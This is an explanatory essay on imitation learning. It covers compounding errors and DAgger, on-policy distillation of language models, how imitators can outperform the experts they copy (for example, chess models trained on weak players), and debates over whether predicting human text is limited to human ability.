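Imitation can also fail when the learner can do everything the expert does, because each mistake changes the situation it faces next. A car that drifts towards the kerb sees a view of the road that a careful driver never recorded, so it is more likely to steer badly and drift further. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total error can grow with the square of the length of the task.

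Let ε be the probability that the learner makes a mistake in a situation the expert would encounter, let T be the number of steps, and let each bad step add at most 1 to the loss. In the worst case, the learner never recovers from a mistake. It has T chances to make one, and each could spoil up to T steps, so the extra loss is on the order of εT². For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, εT² is 10. A direct calculation gives about 5, because the first mistake tends to come partway through. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the extra loss would be εT, or 0.1.

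To get closer to the lower figure, the learner needs to see how to recover. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. The expert does the task, and the designer trains a policy on the recording.
2. That policy does the task, and the expert gives the right action for every situation it gets into.
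3. The designer adds these answers to the data and trains a new policy on everything collected so far.
4. After many repetitions of steps 2 and 3, the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then on the order of uεT, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On an open road, u is small because a good driver quickly gets back into lane. At the edge of a cliff, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than behavioural cloning's.

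One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, with a track that floats in space. A policy trained only on a human's laps kept falling off, and more laps didn't help, because they were all very similar and contained no recoveries. DAgger used one lap of about 1,000 data points per round, and after 15 rounds its policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The policy that copied it often got stuck right up against an obstacle, a position the expert was never in. DAgger's early policies got stuck there too, but later ones learned from the expert's answers how to get out.

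The gain was much smaller on a handwriting task (from 83.6% to 85.5% of characters correct), probably because a mistake affected only one of the inputs for the next character.

DAgger wouldn't help the robot with the blocks, because whatever position the robot got into, the expert would tell it to move faster than it can. The method supplies the right action for unfamiliar situations, but the learner still has to be able to perform it.

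### When long tasks are no harder to copy

The εT² figure is a worst case, and behavioural cloning often does better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic penalty disappears under four conditions. The designer must train with the logarithmic loss, the cross-entropy that language models already use. The expert must always take the same action in the same situation, the policy must use the same parameters at every step, and the learner must be able to represent the expert's policy.

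The reason is that ε can fall as tasks get longer. If a policy uses the same parameters at every step, a demonstration of 1,000 steps provides ten times as many training examples for those parameters as one of 100 steps. With an ε of 0.001, a learner has about a 10% chance of leaving the expert's path at some point in 100 steps, and a 63% chance in 1,000. If the longer demonstrations reduce ε to 0.0001, the chance over 1,000 steps is again about 10%.

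Human writing doesn't meet the second condition. Foster and colleagues found that when the expert's choices vary, a quadratic dependence can remain in the worst case. A robot with the wrong body or senses doesn't meet the last condition.

Whether the learner can represent the expert seems to matter in practice. Song and colleagues varied the length of their walking tasks from 50 to 450 steps, with learners that couldn't fully match the experts. Errors grew strongly with task length under behavioural cloning, and less under DAgger. Foster and colleagues had found that length had little effect in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert. Song and colleagues infer that errors may compound more because the learner can't match the expert than because it has too few demonstrations. This inference rests on comparing two separate sets of experiments, so it is a reasonable hypothesis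 rather than an established result.

For machines that move continuously, the worst case is exponential rather than quadratic growth in error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves this with two possible physical systems, each with its own expert. The proof assumes that the learner doesn't know the physics, and the demonstrations don't reveal which system it is in. Each expert's way of keeping its own system steady destabilises the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would be a poor imitation. Any policy that imitates well destabilises one of the systems, and tiny errors there grow exponentially.

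Robot engineers often use action chunking, in which a policy chooses its next k actions at once and carries them out without new observations. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that chunking reduces the growth of errors over T steps from as much as 2^T to roughly (k+1)^(T/k). For 20 steps in chunks of ten, the reduction is from about a million to 121. A policy that acts on observations from several steps ago gets the same reduction, so the benefit comes from predicting the expert's actions from older observations, not from chunking itself.

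### On-policy distillation in language models

A language model also has to continue from its own mistakes, but supervised fine-tuning doesn't show it any. If it makes an early arithmetic error, its next step follows a line that may appear nowhere in its training examples.

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to this problem. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer. A teacher model then reads it and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. In the simplest version, the penalty for a token is

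log (student's probability) − log (teacher's probability)

and training makes heavily penalised tokens less likely. Averaged over the student's own choices, the penalty equals the KL divergence from student to teacher. The teacher is almost always another model, since no human could do this for every token of thousands of drafts.

*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a question whose answer depends on ice cubes melting in a frying pan. The student model treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher model mostly penalized the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. It gave the final answer almost no penalty, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it.

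The post also cites results from Alibaba's Qwen team on a small model that started at 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems. RL raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about 1,800. The comparison favours distillation because it leaves out the cost of training a teacher with the necessary skill. Developers have still adopted the method; *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models trained with it.

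Differences in ability cause trouble here too, because the penalty uses the same direction of KL divergence that favoured the robot that always fails. It can push a student that can't follow the teacher's best route towards a worse one that the teacher sometimes takes. Language models are less constrained than the robot, since they can in principle write any token. But Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, point out that penalising a token doesn't show the student what to write instead. If the student is very unlikely to write the teacher's preferred token, this simple version gives it little push towards that token.

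A better teacher may even make the student worse. Li, Zuo and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that RL had improved and distilled a slightly higher-scoring 7-billion-parameter model from the same family into it. The student fell back to roughly its level before RL, and it fell just as far when the teacher was an earlier, much weaker version of the student. Despite the gap in their scores, the two teachers favored nearly the same tokens in the situations the student reached. In other cases, distillation failed because the teacher and student reasoned too differently, and fine-tuning the student on the teacher's answers first helped.

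One way to get a teacher that reasons like the student is to use the same model for both. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the teacher is the student with the reference solution added to its prompt. The teacher assigns a probability to each token of the student's attempt without generating any text itself. These probabilities reflect the solution, which the student isn't given.

Li, Zuo and colleagues found that the teacher's signal gets less reliable further into a long answer, and that training becomes unstable at the later tokens first. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead the student after the student makes a mistake, because the teacher then has to judge how to continue from text it would never have written. DAgger has the same weakness when its expert doesn't know how to recover from the learner's mistakes.

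## How an imitator can outperform every expert it copied

The block-stacking robot did worse than the person it copied because it lacked some of the person's abilities. An imitator without that limitation can outperform the people it copies, even though it is trained only to match them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) named this outcome, worked out some of the conditions for it and tested them on chess.

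### Why an exact copy can't beat the best expert

Suppose that k experts all deal with the same range of situations. For each situation x in the training data, one expert, chosen at random with equal chances, supplies the action. Let f_i(y|x) be the probability that expert i takes action y. With enough data, behavioural cloning reproduces the experts' combined frequencies, which are the average of their probabilities:

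f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x)

Every action earns a reward, such as the chance of winning after a chess move, though the policy never sees these rewards in training. Let R(f) be the average reward that a policy f earns over a set of test situations. Transcendence is the case in which the trained policy, f̂, earns more than the best of the experts:

R(f̂) > max R(f_i)

An exact copy of the average can't do this. It takes each action as often as the experts do on average, so its reward is the average of theirs:

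R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max R(f_i)

If an imitator copies three experts who answer 50%, 60% and 70% of questions correctly, it will answer 60% correctly, as if it picked one of them at random for each question.

More data or a bigger network wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes unlimited data and a learner that can fit any function. But it also assumes that the sampler doesn't change the policy's probabilities, and that every expert is equally likely to supply the example in every situation. Real imitators often violate both of these assumptions, and violating either can make transcendence possible.

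### Turning an average into a vote

Suppose three chess players reach the same position many times. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise plays a blunder that the other two never play. Lowering the temperature changes what a copy of the three does:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Exact copy | Copy at T = 0.5 | Copy at T near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best move | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 57% | 100% |
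| Blunder A | 60% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Blunder B | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 14% | 0% |
| Blunder C | 0% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 14% | 0% |

The best move is the group's most common choice, although each player individually favours a different one. Someone who heard one suggestion from each player, and could always tell which was best, would find the best move only 78% of the time, because all three suggest blunders in the other 22%. The copy does better because it draws on how often the players make each move over many games.

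The copy outperforms the players only if it learns from all three and their blunders differ. A model trained on Player 1 alone would always play Blunder A at a temperature near zero. If the three players shared one blunder, that blunder would have a 60% probability in the average, so at the same temperature the copy would play it every time and never find the good move, which each player finds 40% of the time.

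Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote, but an action only needs more support than any other to win, as the best move did with 40%. They prove that an imitator outperforms the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always taking the average policy's most probable action would also outperform that expert.

An imitator can outperform even a single expert if that expert's errors are scattered. For example, a player might know the best move in every position but pick at random from 20 legal moves nine times out of ten. The best move then has a probability of 14.5% and each of the others 4.5%, so a copy sampled at a temperature near zero plays perfectly. Real players are seldom like this, since most tend to repeat particular mistakes, as Player 1 does.

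Another proof covers experts who are perfect in their own area and guess everywhere else. With four such experts and ten possible answers, the right answer gets 32.5% of the vote and each wrong one gets 7.5%, because the three who are guessing spread their votes evenly and the specialist decides the result. This again depends on the errors being spread out. If the other three all believed the same myth, they would outvote the specialist.

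### Copying weak chess players

The idea for the chess experiment came from Maia 1, a program that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 but plays at about 1500. In a blog post also titled *Transcendence*, Zhang and Malach (2024) compare the effect to a beginner on stage who plays whichever move an audience of weak players shouts loudest. Each person in the audience may blunder once or twice in a game, but most of them rarely blunder on the same move.

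Zhang and colleagues trained several ChessFormer models, each with 50 million parameters, using data from about a billion human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500, which is roughly the average rating. The models read each game as text and learned to predict the next character. The researchers did not give them the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

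To rate the models on the Lichess scale, the researchers first had three levels of the chess engine Stockfish play several hundred games against Maia bots on the site. Their ratings were about 1552, 1842 and 2142. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each Stockfish level, and forfeited any game in which it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. They beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not beat its cap at any temperature.

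The improvement came from a small share of the moves. The researchers took 100 games that the model capped at 1000 had played at the low temperature against the weakest Stockfish. For every move, they also sampled 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1, and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. The lower temperature raised this chance from 37.8% to about 40% on average, but by more than five points in some positions. That fits how weak players often lose, by playing reasonably until they make one terrible move. Even at the low temperature, the model still chose the move Stockfish rated best only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%.

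### Why the 1500 model failed

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same relationship does not hold between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. If so, better players would disagree less, and a vote among them would improve play less.

To check, they sampled a million games from each dataset and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves. They measured how varied the players' choices were by dividing the entropy by its maximum for the number of legal moves. Choices varied most in the data capped at 1000 and least in the data capped at 1500.

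This supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because entropy falls whether players agree on the best move or on a blunder. The measure also covers mostly openings and endgames, since after about move 16 most middlegame positions occur only once in the data.

That is also a problem for the idea of a vote, because a position reached once by one person has only one vote. The network therefore has to pool moves from positions it treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues mapped its internal representations and found that it groups positions partly by which side is winning, although it never saw an evaluation. So it does pool moves in some way, but the theorem doesn't specify how well the pooling has to work.

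Another possible explanation is that all three models ended up near 1500 because a network of this size can't play any better from text alone. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a chess model that follows written instructions about style, provides some evidence against this. Badanin had a range of public models play 1,000 games each against Stockfish. The ChessFormer capped at 1500 was rated 1733, and Chess-GPT, which is the same size and also reads games as text, was rated 1873. These ratings use Stockfish's own scale, so the 1733 doesn't mean that ChessFormer beat its Lichess cap. A network of 50 million parameters can therefore play better than this ChessFormer did, though the comparison doesn't show that the training data made the difference.

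### Copying one very strong player

Badanin also tried to imitate individual grandmasters. Badanin started with a model trained on 26 million games involving players rated at least 2200 on Lichess, then trained separate copies on the moves of 14 top players, using about 1,000 to 10,000 games for each. The models always played their most probable legal move, equivalent to a temperature of zero.

The starting model was rated 1890, and the 14 copies were rated between 1850 and 1910. The copy of Magnus Carlsen, at 1903, would score about 36% against a level of Stockfish that Carlsen would beat almost every time. The copy of Hikaru Nakamura fit its player most closely in training, but it was the weakest of the 14.

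A low temperature isn't enough by itself. The proofs assume that the learner has unlimited data and can represent any policy, and neither was true of these copies. A grandmaster finds many moves by calculating several turns ahead, and a network that picks each move in one pass probably can't reproduce that. A few thousand games also contain too few similar positions to separate a player's habits from the player's lapses. It may be easier to outperform a group of weak players than to match one strong player.

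Evidence from outside chess is thinner. Zhang and colleagues simulated five experts who labeled data using slightly wrong versions of a correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best of them when the experts differed a lot and the temperature was low. In another test, lower temperatures helped language models of up to 7 billion parameters answer questions about Wikipedia passages. That test didn't compare the models with the people whose text they learned from, so it shows that removing noise helps, but not that the models outperformed those people.

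### A made-up world with unreliable experts

People write about different subjects, whereas chess players all play the same game. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes three ways for an imitator to outperform its sources. Skill denoising is the vote described above, in which everyone covers the same subject and their errors cancel out. Skill selection is answering each question the way people who know the subject would. Skill generalisation is combining what several people know to answer a question that none of them could.

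To test each of these, Abreu and colleagues built an imaginary world of about 25,000 entities, such as people and countries, connected by 54,500 facts. They took the pattern of connections from the public database Wikidata and had a language model invent the names, so that no model could have learned the facts beforehand. Each simulated expert believes some true facts and some plausible false ones. For example, an expert might name the wrong country when saying where someone comes from, but wouldn't name a profession. The experts write short paragraphs about the entities, and a language model trains on these paragraphs. The researchers then check how many true facts the model can complete.

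In the denoising test, every expert covered the whole world but got only some of the facts right. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts, a small model (GPT-2) completed over 80% of the facts correctly at a temperature of zero. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. A vote works here because, on a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer while the other 80 scatter their answers over many wrong ones. With only a few experts, the right answer may get no more votes than a wrong one.

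### Letting the right person answer

Real people who know little about a subject tend to share the same misconceptions, so a vote would confirm those misconceptions. An imitator can still do well if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it.

Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each kind of question, both experts score 60%. A model that exactly imitates their combined writing also scores 60% if each expert wrote half of the text on each subject. But if each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, the model scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% on each subject. It outperforms both experts without any change in sampling temperature because most of the text it imitates on each subject comes from the expert in that subject.

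For two experts, a and b, and a sampler that leaves the probabilities unchanged, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence requires

E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0

Here r_x(f_a) is the reward expert a earns on question x, g(a|x) is the share of the training examples on x that expert a supplies, and E is the average over the test questions. So each expert has to supply more of the examples on the questions where they have the advantage. In the example, both brackets are 0.6 for legal questions and −0.6 for cryptography, so their product averages 0.36.

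The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were nearly as good at cryptography as the cryptographer, the formula could still give a positive value, but copying the lawyer alone would work better than copying both.

In the imaginary world, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas and gave each expert different strengths. A setting called α controlled how closely the experts stuck to what they knew. An expert who knows a share s of the facts in an area writes about each one with probability αs + (1 − α). In an area where they know nothing, experts write nothing when α is 1, but when α is 0.8 they write about one in five of the facts and get them wrong. The model's accuracy rose with α, and with enough experts and a high α it was nearly perfect even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts.

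The wrong facts were still random substitutions, so voting probably contributed to that result. A harder test would give everyone outside a field the same wrong belief.

Cunningham (2023) described the same mechanism two years earlier in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. A language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist, because hydrologists write about water, and questions about astrology like an astrologer. Cunningham conjectured that if two people with different knowledge both wrote down their guesses about everything, a model would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person on the questions that person knew best.

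Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, made the choice of whom to copy explicit. They trained a policy while estimating how skilled each demonstrator was in each situation, so that it could ignore demonstrators' actions in situations they handled poorly. The policy could outperform even the best demonstrator, and the method beat its competitors in 21 of 23 tests, which included chess and robot control. Ordinary next-token prediction doesn't explicitly estimate skill, so it depends on the experts staying within their subjects.

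Selection also shows that transcendence can be a modest claim. The copy of the lawyer and the cryptographer beats both of them overall, but it is worse at law than the lawyer. Transcendence is the third of Cunningham's four levels of superhuman performance: beating the average person, beating the average of everyone's answers, beating the best person overall, and beating whoever is best at each question.

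Cunningham argues that an imitator can't reach the fourth just by reducing noise and pooling expertise. That seems right for pooling, which can at most match the specialist, but too strict for noise reduction, since the copy of the three chess players did better than the best of their three suggestions.

### Questions that none of the experts could answer

Combining what different people know can go further, as in this simple case from Cunningham, with numbers added. One person knows that x + y + z = 10 and x − y + z = 4, and can work out that y is 3. Another knows that x + y + z = 10 and x + y − z = 6, and can work out that z is 2. Neither can work out x − y − z. Someone who knows all three equations can also work out that x is 5, so x − y − z is 0.

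Abreu and colleagues looked for the same effect with two-step questions about their imaginary world, such as which award the screenwriter of Glyndor Aetheralis received. One expert may know who the screenwriter is and another which award that person won. This time, the experts made no errors, and each knew a single area. The researchers trained a Llama model with a billion parameters on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They also trained it on 80,000 two-step facts that lay within one expert's knowledge, which taught it what such questions look like. They then tested it on about 65,000 two-step questions that required one fact from each of two experts.

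| | Correct answers to two-step questions across experts |
|---|---|
| Guessing from simple patterns in the data | about 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| More varied wording of the single facts | 37% |
| Writing down the intermediate answer first | over 60% |

The model could complete nearly all the single facts, so it usually had both facts it needed and failed to connect them. Preliminary runs suggested that a larger model would help little. Writing down the intermediate answer helps because it splits the question in two. Once the model has named the screenwriter, it only has to recall which award that person won, and one expert has written about that. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns a generalisation problem back into a selection problem.

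Their explanation for why a model would learn to connect facts is that training favours simple solutions. Memorising the two-step examples one by one takes 80,000 table entries. Storing the single facts takes 54,500, plus the space needed to represent a general procedure for chaining two facts. If the procedure takes up less space than 25,500 entries, chaining is the simpler solution, and it also works when the two facts come from different experts.

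The experiment only partly supports this. Unless the procedure for chaining facts is very complex, the model should have learned it, but it got about two-thirds of the questions wrong. Accuracy also rose steadily as the researchers added two-step examples, whereas a switch from memorising to chaining should have produced a jump. A preference for simplicity may explain why the model does some chaining, but it doesn't predict how much.

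*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) uses chess to measure how far imitation extends beyond its examples. A network learned to copy Stockfish's preferred moves, with every position containing an unusual set of pieces, such as three white queens, excluded from its training data. In positions with more pieces of one type than a game starts with, 97% of the network's moves were still legal, although nothing restricted it to legal moves. It chose Stockfish's preferred move in 30% of these positions, compared with 56% of ordinary ones. On boards with up to 15 knights, 90% of its moves were legal but only 2% matched Stockfish's choice.

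The network had therefore learned rules that still worked in positions unlike any it had seen, but its skill carried over less well. Puzzles were an exception, perhaps because they usually have one clearly best move. The network found Stockfish's top move in 68% of puzzles with unusual pieces and 71% of ordinary ones. This isn't transcendence, because the network had only one expert to copy, but an imitator that combines several people's knowledge has to generalise in a similar way.

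### Skills that nobody demonstrated

Zhang and colleagues call their result "just denoising of errors" and see no evidence in it that low temperatures lead to new abstract reasoning, or to solutions that a human expert couldn't devise. In their theory, a vote can only pick a move that at least one of the players already makes. A gain of 500 rating points is substantial, and a series of such moves may produce a game nobody has played before, but none of the moves has to come from an idea the players lacked. Voting also reduces variety, which matters more in fiction than in chess.

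Abreu and colleagues go further, since an answer that combines two people's knowledge may be new to both. But they say their three modes don't cover what they call "skill discovery", which they leave for others to study. Programs that learn by self-play can discover strategies nobody showed them, but their training rewards winning rather than imitating anyone.

Cunningham lists two more ways for an imitator to beat people. In one, a model learns to predict people's judgements, then searches for something they would rate highly. This can work because people can often recognise a persuasive text or a beautiful picture that they couldn't have made themselves, but it takes more than copying examples.

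The other way requires a model that makes different assumptions from people. Suppose astronomers had recorded the positions of the planets for years without noticing that they move in cycles. A model trained to predict the records might pick up the cycles anyway. Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model doing this, but said the result would depend on the prompt. If someone asked the model where Venus will be on 16 June, it should give the answer a person would give based on their mistaken theory. If the prompt instead began "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model should give the position an astronomer would have seen.

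## Whether predicting people is capped at human ability

Cunningham's imaginary astronomers recorded planetary motions they didn't understand, so a model might have to understand more than they did to predict their records. Yudkowsky argued more generally in 2023 that language models are predictors rather than imitators, and that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He was answering the claim that a model trained on human text can't become smarter than the people who wrote the text, because it has no use for abilities they lacked.

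### Factoring someone else's numbers

His clearest example is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote the line "8633, 89, 97" only had to multiply 89 by 97. A model that reads from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factor it to predict the rest. If it can't, and gives each of the 21 two-digit primes an equal chance, it assigns 89 a probability of about 5% and incurs a cross-entropy loss of about 3.0. A model that can factor incurs almost none. With primes hundreds of digits long, multiplying is still easy for a computer, but factoring is so hard that much of internet security has depended on that difficulty.

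An imitator, in Yudkowsky's sense, only has to write something the author might have written. If the text contains a product of two primes, an imitator can choose its own primes and multiply them, but a predictor has to anticipate the numbers the author chose. Despite its name, behavioural cloning trains predictors, because its cross-entropy loss depends on the probability the model assigns to the action the demonstrator took.

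Yudkowsky thought that much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. The results section of a scientific paper reports findings that the researchers may not have been able to foresee. Other passages took someone hours to write, but the model gets only a fixed amount of computation for each token. Predicting mistakes can also take extra ability. An actor who can work out which errors you will make, and then makes them on stage, isn't necessarily as error-prone as you are.

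*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a 2025 article on the website If Anyone Builds It, replaces Cunningham's imaginary astronomers with a real one, Tycho Brahe. Johannes Kepler later used Brahe's records of Mars to find laws of planetary motion that Brahe never found. A model trained only on texts written up to 1601 would predict Brahe's journal better if it captured those laws. The article claims only that a model could do this in principle, and notes that language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

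### What a real model would learn

An objective can reward an ability that training never produces. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption. A policy trained on this game might still win only a third of the time, like someone who ignores the message. We couldn't infer how clever that policy was from the difficulty of perfect play.

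Real networks also have limited capacity, so they lower their average penalty most by learning patterns that are common and take little capacity to learn. If lists of prime factors made up one token in a billion, learning to factor would lower the average penalty by about three billionths. Learning to predict commas slightly better would probably lower it more.

The commenter who objected in most detail accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion but disputed his claim that GPT-4's training task was harder than being a human. The commenter argued that human brains also minimise prediction error, in their case about sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. Physicists looking for the Higgs boson, for example, had to predict what vast numbers of particle collisions would look like. On this view, a useful comparison between people and GPT-4 has to start with the differences in what they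 have to predict and in the memory and computation they can use. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the idea that imitating text can't lead beyond human ability, and the commenter agreed that this idea was wrong.

The commenter also doubted that a model would predict errors the way the actor does. Predicting random slips one by one isn't worth the effort, and the easiest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to reproduce the thinking behind it. If so, training a predictor may produce something close to an imitator.

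### What the model shows

A model may also have abilities it doesn't display. If it continues a weak chess player's game, the best prediction is a weak move, however well the network can evaluate the position. Another commenter therefore expected that a model trained on human chess games would devote its capacity to modelling how someone like Magnus Carlsen thinks, and would lose badly to Stockfish.

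Someone replied that the order of the text matters here too, and predicted superhuman chess. If the training data name the winner before listing the moves, a user can begin with "White wins" and get the moves of a winner. Suppose people playing White find a strong move 20% of the time and win 80% of those games, compared with 40% after the move they usually play. The strong move then appears in 33% of the games White won. The prompt improves the model's play, but the model would still choose the weaker move two times in three. Superhuman chess would take a much larger effect.

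A third commenter suggested testing where a model's ability comes from by asking it to predict how a news story will end, then asking it to continue the text of a person reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human thought. If the first does, the model has picked up knowledge about news that people don't put into their reasoning. The commenter expected each method to do better in some respects, and thought copying human steps would be more useful for most economically valuable work.

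Cohen and Hutter's safety argument relies on the model behaving like the people it imitates. A model that knows more than people still behaves like them if it continues their texts as they would. But a different prompt, or further training, could bring out abilities that no demonstrator had.

### People playing the prediction game

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested people on the task that base models learn. A website showed players a random web text and asked for the next token, then revealed the answer and asked for the one after it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right on average. GPT-3 got 56% right on the same data, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored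 between 26% and 32%.

The game is a little unfair to people, because they don't think in tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. They weren't sure why, because leaving out the other tokens also removed many rare names, which models handle better than people do.

A second experiment tried to measure players' probabilities as well as their best guesses. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, so the researchers asked 54 people to compare the true next token with alternatives generated by a small version of GPT-2, one at a time. If "coffee" seems twice as likely as the true word, "tea", and "water" half as likely, and nothing else is possible, then "tea" has a probability of 1/(1 + 2 + 0.5), or 29%. The researchers used people's answers to estimate the full sum. People again did worse than the small GPT-2. This evidence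 is weaker, because players could choose from only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and the method heavily penalizes overconfidence.

GPT-2 wrote much less coherent text than people do, so these results don't mean that it was better with language. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them, using many details that don't affect whether a text makes sense. In the online discussion of the experiment, someone compared this to a robot trained to copy tennis players. Most people would say the robot had reached human level when it could play as well as a human, not when it could predict a player's next muscle movement. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can predict better than people and still plan badly, and that its advantage may come from having stored more general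 knowledge.

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) also attributes much of the advantage to memory. An English-speaking child has come across at most 100 million words by age 12, while Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. A model is therefore more likely than most readers to name Tupelo as Elvis Presley's birthplace. It also keeps an exact record of the text it is reading, so it predicts repeated passages with near certainty, which people can't do.

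People read predictable words faster, so reading times indirectly measure what they expect. Oh and Linzen report that in earlier studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. Studies from about 2022 onwards, which used more powerful models, found that past a certain point, models that predict text better match reading times worse.

Guessing games may also understate what people can predict. If none of 40 people guesses a word, its estimated probability is zero, even if readers find it far less surprising than other words nobody guessed. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, present evidence that this low resolution is one reason model probabilities predict reading effort better than human guesses do. They want experiments to test whether people's expectations are as fine-grained as the models'.

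### Copying someone who is learning

A person who is bad at the prediction game, or at chess, can get better. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving for as long as it exists, and points out that most current AI systems lack it. A language model normally remembers nothing from one conversation to the next. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), argues that a model doesn't gain this ability by copying a learner.

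Byrnes imagines a deep Q network, a program that learns Atari games by reinforcement learning, going from random to skilled play over a million moves. A transformer trains to predict each move, then its developers freeze its weights and let it continue playing by itself. Byrnes doesn't expect the transformer to keep improving for another ten million moves until it finds strategies that weren't in its training data, though the deep Q network might.

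The deep Q network improves because a learning algorithm keeps changing its weights. The transformer imitating it has fixed weights, so it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes in its temporary activations. An ideal predictor that considered every possible program could reproduce that effect, since one of those programs is the deep Q network together with its learning algorithm, but a transformer can only get as close as its own computations allow. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps lead to is to run them, and that doing so is no longer imitation learning.

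Byrnes makes the same point about a person called Joe. A language model can imitate Joe today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory. But he thinks it can't imitate the month of study itself, at least not in a way that would carry over to someone spending years building a field nobody has written about yet.

### Notes as a substitute for learning

Language models can learn from text in their prompts, which researchers call in-context learning. Byrnes accepts that this can have the same effect as a few weight changes, but doubts that it can produce understanding of a new field. He proposes training a model on data with all linear algebra removed, then giving it a textbook on the subject. He predicts that it couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the book, because each idea builds on earlier ones and the network has only a limited number of layers to work through them before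 it produces a token.

One commenter replied that the model could write notes. Each token it writes goes back in at the first layer, so a conclusion that took all the layers to reach can be the starting point when it computes the next token. Byrnes answered that notes are just more text. A textbook is already a good set of notes, and a model that can't follow the book won't follow its own notes either. A human student can learn from the book because her brain changes as she reads. The commenter countered that RL could teach a model to write explanations suited to itself, and to try a different one when the first fails. Byrnes pointed out that nobody had done the experiment. It would test his claim much better than current models can, because their training data already covers nearly every established field.

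Another reply was that the limit comes from transformers rather than from imitation. In principle, a network that updates a memory at every step could learn a learning rule by copying it. One commenter tried this on a very small scale, with an algorithm that learns which of several slot machines pays best. The commenter trained a network on 50-step records of the algorithm and reported that it went on learning successfully up to step 100. So imitation may be able to transfer a simple learning rule, but Byrnes doubts that this would work in practice for anything as complicated as a large neural network.

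Some researchers have trained transformers on the learning histories of RL agents, a method called algorithm distillation, and reported that the transformers learn to learn. Byrnes thinks the researchers have confused this with learning the agents' strategies. If you watch a friend take an hour to beat the boss in a video game, and then beat it yourself in five minutes, you have learned how to beat that boss. He suggests ending the recorded histories while the agent is still improving and checking whether the transformer goes on to exceed the agent's best score. A commenter offered a graph from one paper as a counterexample, but withdrew it after realising that the agent had probably trained for much longer than the graph showed.

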